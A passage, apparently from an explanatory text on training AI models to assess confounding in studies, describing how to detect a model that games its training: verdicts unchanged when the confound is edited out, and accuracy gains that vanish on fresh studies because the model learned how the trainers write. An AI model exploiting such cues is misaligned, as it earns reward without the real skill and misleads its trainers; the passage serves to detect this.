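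A more serious sign is a verdict that stays the same after someone edits the confounding out of the study. Even a good model will fail some of these pairs. If B's errors are independent, it gets both versions right 64% of the time, gives both the same verdict 32% of the time, and gets both wrong 4% of the time. Policy A always gives both versions the same verdict. A rising share of unchanged verdicts is a warning even if overall accuracy looks good. As with the training cases, the edits should include several kinds of changes.

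Gains can also disappear on fresh studies. If accuracy on the training studies rises from 80% to 92% while accuracy on studies from another source stays at 80%, the model has probably learned something about how the trainers write their studies. With 200 fresh studies, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so a 12-point gap is informative but a 3-point gap could easily be chance. Once the trainers have used the fresh studies to choose between versions of a reward, they have begun to optimise for those studies too, and they need new ones.
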